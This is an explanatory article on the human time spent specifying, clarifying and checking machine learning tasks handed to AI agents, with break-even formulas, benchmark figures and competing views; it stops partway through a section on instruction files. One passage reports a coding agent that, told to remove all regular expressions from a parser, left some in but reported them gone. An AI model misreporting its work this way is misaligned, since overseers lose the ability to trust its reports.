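# Specification cost in delegating machine learning work to AI systems

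## What it costs a researcher to hand a task to an AI agent

Specification cost is the human time spent working out what one wants from a task and writing down what it requires, so that someone else can do it. Managers and clients have always spent this time. Machine learning researchers now do so when they hand work to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, running code and using tools, with little or no human input between steps. An agent can edit a training script, launch the run, read the logs and plot the result, but someone must first tell it which script, run and result. For a small experiment, explaining the task can take about as long as the hands-on work.

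Delegation saves time only if specifying the task, answering the agent's questions, checking its results and redoing failed work take less time than doing the task oneself. Most measurements of this time come from software engineering, where automated tests can often show whether the work is done. Machine learning research uses much the same code and tools, but its runs can take hours or days, its results vary by chance from run to run, and two competent people may disagree about whether an experiment answered the question. The software engineering figures are therefore a rough guide to machine learning research.

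### One short request

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to "test whether warmup length matters for our fine-tuning run." Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller dataset. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters, climbs from near zero to its peak. A colleague who sat in last week's meeting would know what to do, but an agent without that background would still need to know which model and data to use, how many repeats to run, how to measure success, how much computing it can use, and how large a difference would count.

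Each gap can change the answer. In the experiments of *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025), language models of 70 million and 160 million parameters trained well at high peak learning rates with warmup and significantly worse without it. Those models were trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning, but it shows that the answer can depend on a setting the request doesn't mention. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) studies fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. Warmup made only a marginal difference to accuracy in that study, but it made results more robust to changes in batch size (the number of examples per training step). Whether warmup matters therefore depends on whether the researcher wants the best accuracy or a recipe that still works when new hardware requires a different batch size. The length of the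 warmup is also ambiguous, because changing the batch size changes the number of steps in a run, so 100 steps and 3% of the run may be equal at one batch size but not at another.

Results also vary by chance. Two runs of the same recipe differ if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that set the initial values and the order of the data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), fine-tuning with five seeds gave accuracies on COPA, a reasoning task, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points (a variance of 12.83). A one-point effect from warmup would be hard to distinguish from that variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared recipes on single runs, then reran one recipe with new seeds and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote. An agent that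 runs each warmup length once and reports the best result has still done what the researcher asked, because the request didn't specify repeated runs.

A fuller version of the request might read: "Fine-tune our 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on the support-ticket data. Compare warmup of 0, 3 and 10% of steps, with five seeds each. Keep the peak learning rate, batch size and decay schedule as they are. Report accuracy on the held-out set. Claim a difference only if it clearly exceeds the spread between seeds. Stop at 60 GPU-hours." The researcher can type this in two minutes but needs longer to decide on five seeds and on what the agent should do if the fifteen runs need more than 60 GPU-hours.

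### Where the human time goes

The researcher first specifies the task by supplying the goal, context, constraints and test of success. In each clarification round that follows, the agent asks a question or the researcher corrects it, and the work continues with the new information. The researcher then spends time on the acceptance check, which is the test, metric or inspection they use to decide whether to use the result. If the result fails the check, somebody has to redo the work.

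Supplying context often takes much of the effort of specifying a task. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of its model Claude. One named the "cold start problem" as probably the biggest obstacle, because they knew a great deal about how their team's code worked that Claude did not, and they would rather do the job themselves than perfect the prompt. Another would not use Claude for a task of under ten minutes. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people running several coding agents at once, gives a rough measure of how long people take to launch their first agent. Without the study's new interface, participants spent 27% of a 16-minute task, a little over four minutes, before doing so. With it, they spent 25% of a 12-minute task. That time includes setting up separate workspaces as well as writing instructions. These were short software tasks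 with the goal already given, so a researcher who still has to choose the metric has more to do before launching an agent.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report a survey that asked employees of the software company JetBrains how they had lost time with coding agents. Of 67 substantive answers from technical staff, 49% described wrong or poor output, 24% trouble with tools and access, 21% prompting, supplying context and steering, and 18% verification. One respondent had found a point at which "time spent on prompting and reviewing exceeds the time savings". The percentages are shares of answers, not of time lost, so they do not show that bad output takes more time than prompting. The categories also overlap, since an agent may produce the wrong thing because the user did not specify what they wanted.

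### Two published accountings

Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gives an equation comparing the single cost of doing a coding task directly with the five costs of delegating it: context, specification, review, recovery from failures, and the worker's own running cost. In Jain's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, a large commercial model, delegated bounded coding jobs to a much smaller open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Costs are in dollars at list price. Jain measured only the large model's share, and the records do not separate specification from review. Nearly every term also applies to a human delegator, measured in minutes instead of dollars. Delegation is not necessarily cheap even when the worker is, since in both studies that compared it with direct work, the large model cost less per verified success when it did the work itself.

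For minutes of human time the best-known comparison is OpenAI's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering, and analysed time and cost on 220 of them. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks by hand. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. The analysis supposes that the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and, if it is not good enough, does the whole task by hand:

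expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which expert graders preferred the model's work to a human professional's. For GPT-5, the sum is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues also work out what happens if the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

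| Model | Win rate | Speedup counting only the model's time | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With GPT-4o, the professional would have been better off without AI, and repeated tries more than doubled the time. Costs followed the same pattern. Doing the work by hand cost $361, and reviewing the AI's output cost $86. GPT-5 made the work 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries.

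The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the request. The professionals who built the benchmark had written full instructions in advance, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. GPT-5 also did worse when they shortened the prompts. By the formula, one try with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes, so a professional who needed 45 minutes to write the request would have saved no time.

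All four models are now old, and the win rates have changed. In *Management as AI superpower*, a post on One Useful Thing, the business school professor Ethan Mollick cites a later result in which GPT-5.2 tied or beat the experts 72% of the time, and puts the saving at about three hours on a seven-hour task. Using 72% in the GDPval formula and leaving everything else unchanged gives nearly the same saving, 177 minutes. Mollick counts the time to request, wait for and evaluate an output as a single overhead, which a person may incur several times before getting an acceptable one.

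### A break-even rule

Putting the missing term back, and leaving out the minutes in which only the agent is busy, gives a simple rule. Delegation saves active human time, the minutes a person actually spends on the task, when

specification + clarification + checking + (chance of failure × time by hand) < time by hand

The following numbers for the warmup test are invented for illustration. Editing configuration files, launching runs and plotting the results by hand would take the researcher 40 minutes. Delegating the test takes 12 minutes to write the specification, 4 minutes for each of two clarification rounds, and 8 minutes to check the result. The result has a 0.3 chance of being unusable, in which case the researcher has to do the test by hand, and this adds an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes. The expected total is 12 + 8 + 8 + 12 = 40 minutes, so delegating saves no time on average,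 even though the agent's result is usable seven times out of ten.

The overhead here is 28 minutes, and dividing it by the chance of success gives the shortest task worth delegating: 28 / 0.7 = 40 minutes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe such a threshold as a "complexity floor", below which the overhead of delegating can exceed the value of the task. They were thinking of networks of agents hiring other agents, but the reasoning is the same. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that overhead also limits the speedup. However good the model becomes, the speedup cannot exceed the time by hand divided by the time spent specifying, waiting and checking. In the warmup example, a flawless agent with no waiting time would make the researcher 40 / 28, or about 1.4, times as fast.

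Other numbers give other answers. All the rows below are illustrative, in minutes of human time.

| Case | By hand | Specification and clarification | Checking | Expected redoing | Total if delegated | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup test | 40 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40 | 0 |
| Four-hour task, same overhead | 240 | 20 | 8 | 72 | 100 | 140 |
| Four-hour task, overhead doubled, failure chance 0.5 | 240 | 40 | 16 | 120 | 176 | 64 |
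| Same specification, ten datasets | 400 | 20 | 80 | 120 | 220 | 180 |
| Ten datasets, but repeats by hand take 15 minutes | 175 | 20 | 80 | 52.5 | 152.5 | 22.5 |

A longer task helps only if the overhead grows more slowly than the task. If the overhead also grew sixfold, the four-hour task would save nothing either. Longer tasks also tend to fail more often. In GDPval, the models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. With the original overhead, though, the four-hour task would still break even at a failure chance of 88%.

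If a researcher wants the same comparison on ten datasets, one specification and its two clarification rounds serve all ten, and their time per dataset drops from 40 minutes to 22. But a researcher working by hand can reuse the first script, so the second dataset may need only 15 minutes. Most of the time saved by delegating then disappears, as the last row shows. If the shared specification names the wrong metric, all ten results are useless, so it is worth checking the first before launching the other nine.

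### Active time, elapsed time and extra work

The rule covers a person's time but not elapsed time, and in machine learning the two can differ greatly. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran neural network experiments for about ten weeks. Roughly 90% of that time went on training or waiting in a queue for processors, and 10% on the agent's activity, so an infinitely fast agent would have finished about a week sooner. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where research agents try to improve AI systems by training them, waiting and grading took 76 to 91% of elapsed time on one benchmark and 35 to 95% on another.

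Human monitoring took one to two hours a day during the active phases of those ten weeks, in addition to the recorded interventions. If the active phases had filled every working day, monitoring alone would have taken 50 to 100 hours. Watching an agent in case it gets stuck takes active time even when nothing happens, and an estimate that counts only writing and reviewing leaves out this time.

A researcher loses little time waiting for an agent if they do something else meanwhile, but the time they spend on the delegated task is then hard to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on AI tools with open-source developers. Some of them found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they had worked on an unrelated one while the agent ran. In a separate analysis of transcripts from its own staff's coding sessions, METR (2026) counted every ten-minute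 window in which a person typed at least one message, and counted each window once even if several agents were running. This method avoids double-counting, but it records a twenty-second reply as ten minutes and misses any window in which the researcher only reads output.

Even a task that takes few minutes to delegate saves no time if nobody would have done it by hand. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was of this kind, including exploratory work and small tools that were nice to have. METR looked at eight proposed code changes by one staff member and found that about three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. Those changes accounted for almost half of the estimated time to make all eight by hand. If the researcher would never have run the warmup test by hand, delegating it takes 28 minutes and saves none, and they would not redo it by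 hand if the agent failed. Those 28 minutes give a 70% chance of a usable answer, so the test may still be worth running if such an answer is worth more than 40 minutes of the researcher's time. But counting the task as 40 minutes saved would overstate how much time the agent saved the researcher that week.

### What the rule assumes

The harshest assumption, which GDPval also makes, is that a failed attempt is worth nothing. Lijo shows that if a failed draft needs only a trivial repair, GPT-5's speedup on one try rises from 1.12 to 3.56. The true figure lies somewhere between. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, the experts most often rated it acceptable but subpar. A failed warmup test might likewise produce a working launch script and a wrong plot. If that halves the time spent redoing the work, delegating the task in the 40-minute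 example saves 6 minutes.

Under the rule, the researcher also returns to manual work after one failure, but most people would correct the agent and try again. If a second try takes another 4 minutes of correction and 8 minutes of checking, and has the same chance of success, the expected total falls from 40 minutes to about 35. Retrying helps only if the failures are independent, since an agent that failed because it could not access the data will fail again.

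Real checking misses some failures, but the rule treats it as catching all of them. A wrong conclusion about warmup may affect months of later runs, yet under the rule a researcher who skims the plot and moves on looks faster than one who finds the mistake. Lijo argues for counting the errors that checking misses as well as the minutes spent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) is another formal treatment of how thoroughly to check.

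A researcher would spend some of the specification time even without an agent, because doing the test by hand also requires choosing seeds and a metric. If the agent fails, the researcher does not have to make these decisions again. If 6 of the 12 minutes went to such decisions, redoing the test by hand would take 34 minutes instead of 40, and the total would drop to about 38. The correction is larger for research tasks that consist mostly of making decisions.

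Finally, the rule leaves out computing costs and treats all minutes as equal. Eight minutes spent reading someone else's training code may be more tiring than the same time spent writing one's own. Among the technical staff using agents at JetBrains, 31% said in the survey that the agents had raised their cognitive load, and 51% said the agents had lowered it.

### Four views of the cost

People who build, study and use agents disagree about which part of delegating a task deserves attention. Some think describing a research task is most of the work, because little remains to hand over once a researcher has decided exactly what to run and what would count as an answer. Others expect researchers to need to write less as agents get better at finding missing context or guessing it correctly. A third group would have researchers specify a measurable goal and leave the method to the agent. A fourth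 thinks checking results takes more effort than describing tasks, so shortening the instructions is the wrong priority.

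## The view that describing a research task is most of the work

Some programmers and researchers think that in serious work, writing the specification often takes as long as doing the task by hand, and they give three independent reasons. A description complete enough to determine the result has to be about as detailed as the code. The person delegating the work knows things the agent does not, and writing them down is slow. And in research, people often learn what they want only by doing the work.

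### Detail

The argument from detail is much older than AI agents. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, attacked the idea of instructing computers in ordinary language. Its supporters expected that a machine that understood English would take over some of the programmer's work. Dijkstra answered that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can leave both sides with more to do. He also argued that formal notation, though it looks like a burden, rules out a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He guessed that if people had only ever been able to address computers in ordinary language, computer scientists would have spent most of their effort arriving at a formal system.

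Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, distinguished the essential difficulty of software, working out a precise and detailed design, from the accidental difficulty of expressing that design in a programming language. Brooks wrote that the hard thing is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". This limits how much a tool that only helps with expression can speed up the work. If expression takes a share *a* of the total effort, eliminating it makes the work 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast. A programmer who spends half their time on expression can at most double their speed, and a tenfold gain is possible only if expression takes at least nine-tenths of the time.

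Agents now write much of the code. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and fix flaws in software design proposals, starts from the premise that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to designing the system. It offers this premise as motivation and does not measure it. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez goes further in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), arguing that a description precise enough for agents to work from becomes code itself.

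Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification and invited readers to have their own agents build it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was code in another form, including a list of database fields, an exact formula for the delay before a retry, and step-by-step pseudocode for starting the service. The specification was one-sixth the size of OpenAI's own code. Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to use it to build a Haskell version. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the sample job of creating an empty code repository. Gonzalez concluded that "specifications were never meant to be time-saving devices" and that anyone in a hurry would probably do better to write the code.

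One-sixth is still far from parity. The failed build suggests that the document was too short, but it doesn't show that missing detail was the cause, since an agent can make mistakes implementing a clear requirement. Haskell is also not among the languages agents see most often. Gonzalez replies that an agent that struggles with Haskell cannot reliably generalise beyond its training data. That may be so, but it is a fault in the agent, not the description. Gonzalez's other example has the same weakness. The specification of YAML, a widely used file format, is extremely detailed and comes with its own tests, yet most programs that read YAML do not fully conform to it, so implementation is still hard even when the description is finished.

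Hillel Wayne (2026), in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, objects to the logic of the argument. A specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and a piece of code is one of them. The specification is sufficient if the person requesting the program would be satisfied with any reasonable program in that set. Wayne gives the example of a businessperson who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres, in the form of a text box on a website. The request leaves open which web framework to use, whether the answer appears in a pop-up, and whether to count a mile as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. It is still sufficient if the businessperson is happy with whatever the agent makes.

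The argument from detail holds in full only if every detail of the code matters to the researcher and the agent can fill in none of them by following convention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training script involves 200 choices, the researcher cares about 30 of them, and an agent that follows common practice would get 24 of those 30 right. The researcher then needs to state only six, but doesn't know in advance which six, and so must either think through all 30 or find the mistakes later. The description is much shorter than the code, but the amount of thinking required is not reduced by as much.

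Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, reports a case in which convention supplied nearly all the detail. Claude Code wrote a working coding agent in a single file from a 926-word specification, with no manual edits. Monperrus then gave the same specification to the new agent, which also produced a working agent. A language model had written the specification from a prompt, and an engineer can read it in under five minutes. Monperrus checked by hand that the two programs satisfied the specification, but did not require them to match line by line. Older and smaller models failed.

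Coding agents are now a familiar kind of program, and Monperrus needed only an ordinary one. A researcher who wants a standard fine-tuning run can likewise rely largely on convention to fill in the details, but one who is testing a new training method has to specify the part that is new.

Leaving out details that matter makes results worse, as Onagh and Nayebi (2026) found in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, and agents are not good at supplying them. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an agent had to resolve real software issues, in some conditions with a machine-checked proof that its code met a formal specification. Unaided, it resolved 85.0%. Writing its own specification first did not help. When given a correct specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof tool. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the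 agent still resolved an average of 6.9 percentage points more issues with the correct specification than with that information alone. The paper concludes that producing a correct specification is the bottleneck for verified code. However, the agent resolved about five in six issues without one, and the paper's figures do not show how long a person would need to write one.

In *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026), the programmer Chad Fowler accepts Wayne's definition but agrees with Gonzalez about the economics. He writes that if people have to copy every decision in the code into the description by hand, they have "created two codebases and called one a specification". Fowler expects agents to take over the clerical part of this work, such as extracting constraints from existing code and flagging contradictions, while people decide which constraints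 matter.

Fowler also discusses the worry of another programmer, Mario Zechner, that the model decides whatever the person leaves out. An agent can fill in thousands of details in seconds, and nobody will inspect most of them. In the warmup test, for example, the agent might truncate support tickets that exceed some default length. The researcher would not have thought to mention ticket length, and the final plot would not reveal the problem.

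### Context

Even a short request can take a lot of work if the person has to explain the context first. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. In the interviews, people explained why they sometimes found it faster to do a job themselves than to prompt for it. The "cold start problem" and the engineer who would not delegate a task of under ten minutes both come from these explanations.

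Speed was one of their criteria, but they also preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check, separate from the rest of the project, or boring, and tasks where code quality mattered little. They tended to keep design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowledge of the organisation. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, although some may have taken the phrase to mean that the work needed no checking.

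People also delegated simple work that they knew little about. One person gave Claude most of their infrastructure problems because they did not know Git or Linux well. Delegation is worthwhile for someone in that position because they have little private knowledge to pass on and would be slow doing the work by hand. The same task may not be worth delegating for an expert on the system, who has a great deal to explain and could do it quickly. METR had linked slowdowns from AI tools to similar conditions, in which developers knew the code very well and it was large and complex.

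Machine learning researchers delegated experiments despite missing context. Claude's pre-training team used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. Anthropic compared transcripts from February and August 2025 and found that the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the estimated complexity of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. People may have written longer messages, so fewer turns need not mean they spent less time explaining.

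Both the survey and the interviews are biased, because employees gave their names when assessing their own company's product, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply. The best models they could use were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so their complaints about context apply to the agents of mid-2025.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, gave a more detailed example in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT, and coding models had been of little help. The training code runs on eight processors and must combine the gradients, or corrections to the model, that each one calculates. Programmers normally use a standard component of the PyTorch software library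 for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the models kept trying to bring the standard component back. They also added error handling that the project did not need and called outdated functions.

Karpathy found that explaining what to do in English was "too much typing". It was quicker to go to the right place in the code, type the first few letters and let autocomplete finish. The cursor position and those letters were enough to indicate where the new code belonged and what it was, so he didn't have to write a paragraph of instructions.

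Nanochat comes close to meeting both conditions of the argument from detail. Karpathy cared about how the code was arranged, and the conventional arrangement was not the one he wanted. Agents did help with two parts of the project that did not meet both conditions. One was the code for generating a report, where the details mattered little. The other was a Rust version of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model. Karpathy was fairly new to Rust, but an existing Python version and a set of tests already determined what the code had to do, so there was hardly anything left to specify. Karpathy was describing the models of 2025 and has since changed this way of working.

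### Discovery

Many people who request software do not know exactly what they want, and even those who do may have trouble conveying it. Brooks thought that clients in general do not know, and that nobody could specify a modern program completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. Fowler gives the example of a feature that is logically correct but unusable because it takes eleven seconds to run. People think to specify a time limit only after they see the delay.

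Researchers should expect this more often than software clients should, because they run experiments to learn something they don't know. Suppose the first runs of the warmup test show no difference in accuracy, but two of the fifteen collapse partway through training. The researcher may then realise that they needed to know about stability. They would have asked about accuracy however carefully they had written the first request.

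*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, 2026) makes the argument about alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Africa argues that how soon AI automates a task depends on whether someone has specified it well, how easily people can verify the output, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to go together, and Africa uses them to divide alignment research into four categories.

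| Category | Work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carrying out a specified technical task | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| B | Open-ended technical work within a field | Designing a new test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users | In the middle scenario, agents can do roughly week-long empirical tasks by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
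| C | Formalization, turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, well enough to test for it | AI perhaps doubles researchers' speed, with no step change within 18 months |
| D | Conceptual and strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions are worth pursuing | Probably the last work that AI takes over |

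Africa thinks that most of the research agendas are stuck on formalization rather than execution. In three of five, the researchers say outright that they have not found the right precise questions. An agent can propose twenty ways to formalize a concern, but a person still has to judge which one captures it. The warmup test belongs in category A once the researcher has written the full request. But someone first has to decide whether the team needs the best accuracy or a robust recipe, which is a small piece of formalization.

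Africa's forecasts for technical work draw on benchmark scores and METR's estimates of how long a task agents can complete. The mid-2027 date comes from extending METR's trend. The forecasts for formalization and strategic judgment rest mainly on conversations with researchers and Africa's judgement. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin" and asks readers to suggest benchmarks. The 18 months run until September 2027. Africa says tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a formalization could overturn the forecast, because they would make formalization easier to check and so easier to automate. Alignment is also a hard case, because researchers still disagree about what some of its central terms mean. Much other machine learning work, such as comparing fine-tuning recipes, starts from an agreed metric and needs less formalizing.

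In *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, Andrew Ng (2026), who teaches AI and organises software teams, ranks four kinds of work by how much agents speed them up. The parts of a website that users see come first, followed by the services behind them, infrastructure and, last, research. Agents speed up the writing of research code and help one person keep track of more experiments. But researchers also have to think of hypotheses, interpret results and revise their ideas, and in April 2026 Ng judged that agents helped with research "only marginally".

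Brooks's formula shows how both observations can be true. Ng gives no measurements, but if writing code took, for example, 30% of a researcher's time, an agent that wrote it instantly would make the research 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. The other 70% would include interpreting results, which takes time even if describing the task takes none. Ng's ranking is therefore better evidence that writing code is a small part of research than that describing tasks is the large part.

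Researchers who work by hand also spend time finding out what they want, just as they do choosing seeds and a metric. That time counts against delegation only if doing the work themselves is how they find out. Some people say it is. Karpathy told Patel that building something from scratch forces you to face what you didn't know you didn't understand. An engineer Anthropic interviewed said that debugging by hand means reading code and documents unrelated to the bug, and that this is how you build up a picture of the whole system.

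If seeing results is enough for discovery, agents should make it faster, because they can produce a first version quickly. Brooks recommended rapid prototypes for this purpose, and a researcher at Anthropic described running many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches. In the warmup test, two collapsed runs would look the same whether a person or an agent had launched them. With a new training method, though, the researcher may notice through writing the code that the idea is not yet well defined. The argument from discovery is strongest for that kind of work, and neither the interviews nor Africa's forecast shows how much of a researcher's week it takes up.

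### Writing for an agent and for a colleague

All three concerns appear in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people describe long projects. The researchers recruited 16 professionals from their own institution, including software engineers, researchers and designers, all with extensive experience of AI tools. Participants imagined managing a new team member and chose a complex project that would take a few months. Several chose research, such as designing a benchmark in which agents play negotiation games, or running a follow-up study to a published paper.

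Each participant then had 20 minutes to describe the project to a human colleague and another 20 to describe it to an AI, in an order that varied between participants. Petridis and colleagues told participants that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models, and could write and run code, search the internet and produce documents. The researchers gave no advice on how to write for either reader.

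The documents for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the human averaged 175. The human versions, the "compass" of the title, gave the aim and the reasons for it, suggested possible directions and let the colleague change the plan. In the AI versions, the "railway tracks", all 16 participants prescribed outputs in detail, for instance with templates or lists of documents to produce. Half of them named the sources that the AI should use, and many said when it had to stop and report. One designer planning a home renovation listed planning departments, historical records and social media posts for the AI, and said that a human would need only the first two paragraphs.

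In the interviews, participants explained the difference by what they believed about the two readers:

- They expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One feared that an AI told only to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was a nightmare to maintain, where a colleague would pick something simple.
- They expected it to press ahead when it was unsure, so they wrote in points at which it had to stop.
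- They thought it knew a great deal but might apply the wrong part of it, so they supplied background that they assumed a colleague would have.
- They did not worry about wasting its time. One would hand an AI every file they had ever written, and another would never give a colleague 5,000 files at once.

The last belief makes the word counts harder to interpret. Participants included some of the extra text because they thought the AI needed it, and some because they saw no reason to cut it. Condensing their rambling notes into something short and clear for a human reader was also work. They had the same 20-minute limit for both documents, so the study does not show that writing for an AI takes longer.

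Several participants wanted help earlier. One said people often start without a clear idea of what they want, and another wished the AI would help find ambiguities while they were still writing. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent could first produce a rough draft, or run a miniature version of the whole project, so people could recognise problems instead of having to foresee them. They had not built or tested either idea.

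Nobody carried out any of the 32 descriptions, so the study is evidence of what experienced users believed about the agents of 2025, when the latest models included Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, but not of what those agents needed. An agent given the 175-word version might have asked a sensible question, guessed correctly, or spent a week on the wrong project.

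## The view that better agents need less written down

On this view, a specification only has to contain what the agent cannot find out or guess. Specification cost therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and it falls as agents get better at reading a project, following conventions and remembering what people have told them.

The researcher's fuller request for the warmup test named the model, training method, dataset and measure of success. All of these are probably in last week's launch script, so an agent that opens the script doesn't need them in the request. Suppose this cuts the time to specify the test from 12 minutes to 7 and removes one of the two four-minute clarification rounds. The expected total falls from 40 minutes to 31, so delegating now saves 9 minutes, even if the agent fails as often as before.

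### Reading what is already there

An agent can recover context much as a new colleague would. It searches the repository for the script that launched the last run, opens the configuration file, and reads the logs to see which metric the team tracks. It can also compare old runs that differ only in their seeds. The spread between those runs indicates how many seeds the new test needs, so the researcher could avoid having to choose the number as well as write it down.

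In an early 2026 interview with the podcast No Priors, Andrej Karpathy described telling an agent that he thought he had Sonos speakers at home and asking it to find them. The agent scanned the home network, found the speakers, searched the web for how to control them, and offered to play something in the study. This took about three prompts. To write a full specification, Karpathy would first have had to look up network addresses and commands.

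At OpenAI, agents seem to have taken over some of the explaining that colleagues used to do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own researchers, the company writes that several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents are well suited to debugging broken experiments because they can usually access the error message, the logs and the code.

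A launch script shows which settings the team used, but not why. If someone halved the batch size last week because the larger processors were busy, the agent may copy the smaller batch into fifteen new runs. A better model might notice that the value differs from the one in all earlier runs and ask about it. If the value looks normal and nobody wrote down the reason for it, a better model will not find that reason either.

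### The usual choice

When the project gives no answer, an agent can do what most people would do. People already leave many choices to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in the transcripts and classify who made each one. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change.

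How much an agent does with one instruction also depends on who gives it. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. The gap remained after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work and its value. But the model's rating of expertise depended partly on how precisely people framed their directions, so the result may simply mean that agents do more with a good specification.

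An agent's guess can also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher describes having agents write a parser for a special-purpose programming language. The agents kept using regular expressions, which match patterns in text, to decide whether a word was a variable or a theorem. When that failed, they added rules of thumb, such as treating any word shorter than three characters as a variable. Regular expressions were the right choice elsewhere in the parser, so the researcher could not easily tell which ones were mistakes. When told to remove them all, the agent left some in but reported that they were gone.

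Those models were from late 2025, and better ones should take fewer such shortcuts and report their changes more accurately. But as wrong guesses become rarer, the remaining ones don't get easier to spot, and people may stop looking for them.

### A plan to correct

A person can expose an agent's guesses by having it write a plan first. The person gives a rough goal, and the agent reads the project and lists the steps it plans to take and the assumptions behind them. The person corrects the list before the agent changes anything. For the warmup test, the plan might propose one run each at 100, 500 and 1,000 warmup steps. A researcher who had not thought to mention seeds would probably notice "one run each" and could correct it in a few words.

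The saving depends on which choices the plan lists. In the invented training script, the researcher cares about 30 of the 200 choices, and the agent would get 24 of those 30 right. If the plan lists exactly those 30, and the researcher spends ten seconds reading each one and another thirty correcting each of the six mistakes, the review takes eight minutes. Reading a plan that listed all 200 would take over half an hour. A plan that listed only the choices the agent was unsure about would be quick to read, but it would omit any the agent was confidently wrong about. Better models could therefore improve this way of working by judging more accurately what a particular person would want to see.

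Some developers have handed the approval of plans to agents too. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a note-taking app in 14.6 hours. For each feature, a new agent wrote a plan and a manager agent approved it. The agents built one feature at a time, so a plan that needed human approval overnight would have stopped the work. The manager could catch a plan that contradicted Blahunka's instructions, but it had no other information about what Blahunka wanted.

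### Instructions written once

Some of the information that an agent cannot find or guess stays the same from task to task. For example, a team may always use five seeds, or never touch a certain dataset. People can put such rules in standing context, which is written information that an agent reuses across tasks. The simplest form is a project instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start of a session.

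The number of tasks needed to recover the time spent writing the file is

writing time / net time saved per task

A researcher who spends three hours on a file that saves five minutes a task recovers that time after 36 tasks, or 18 working days at two tasks a day. If five researchers share the file and each delegate two tasks a day, they recover it in less than four working days. A researcher who runs only ten tasks on the project loses 130 minutes.

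Agents may ignore the file, and its contents go out of date. The figures below are illustrative.

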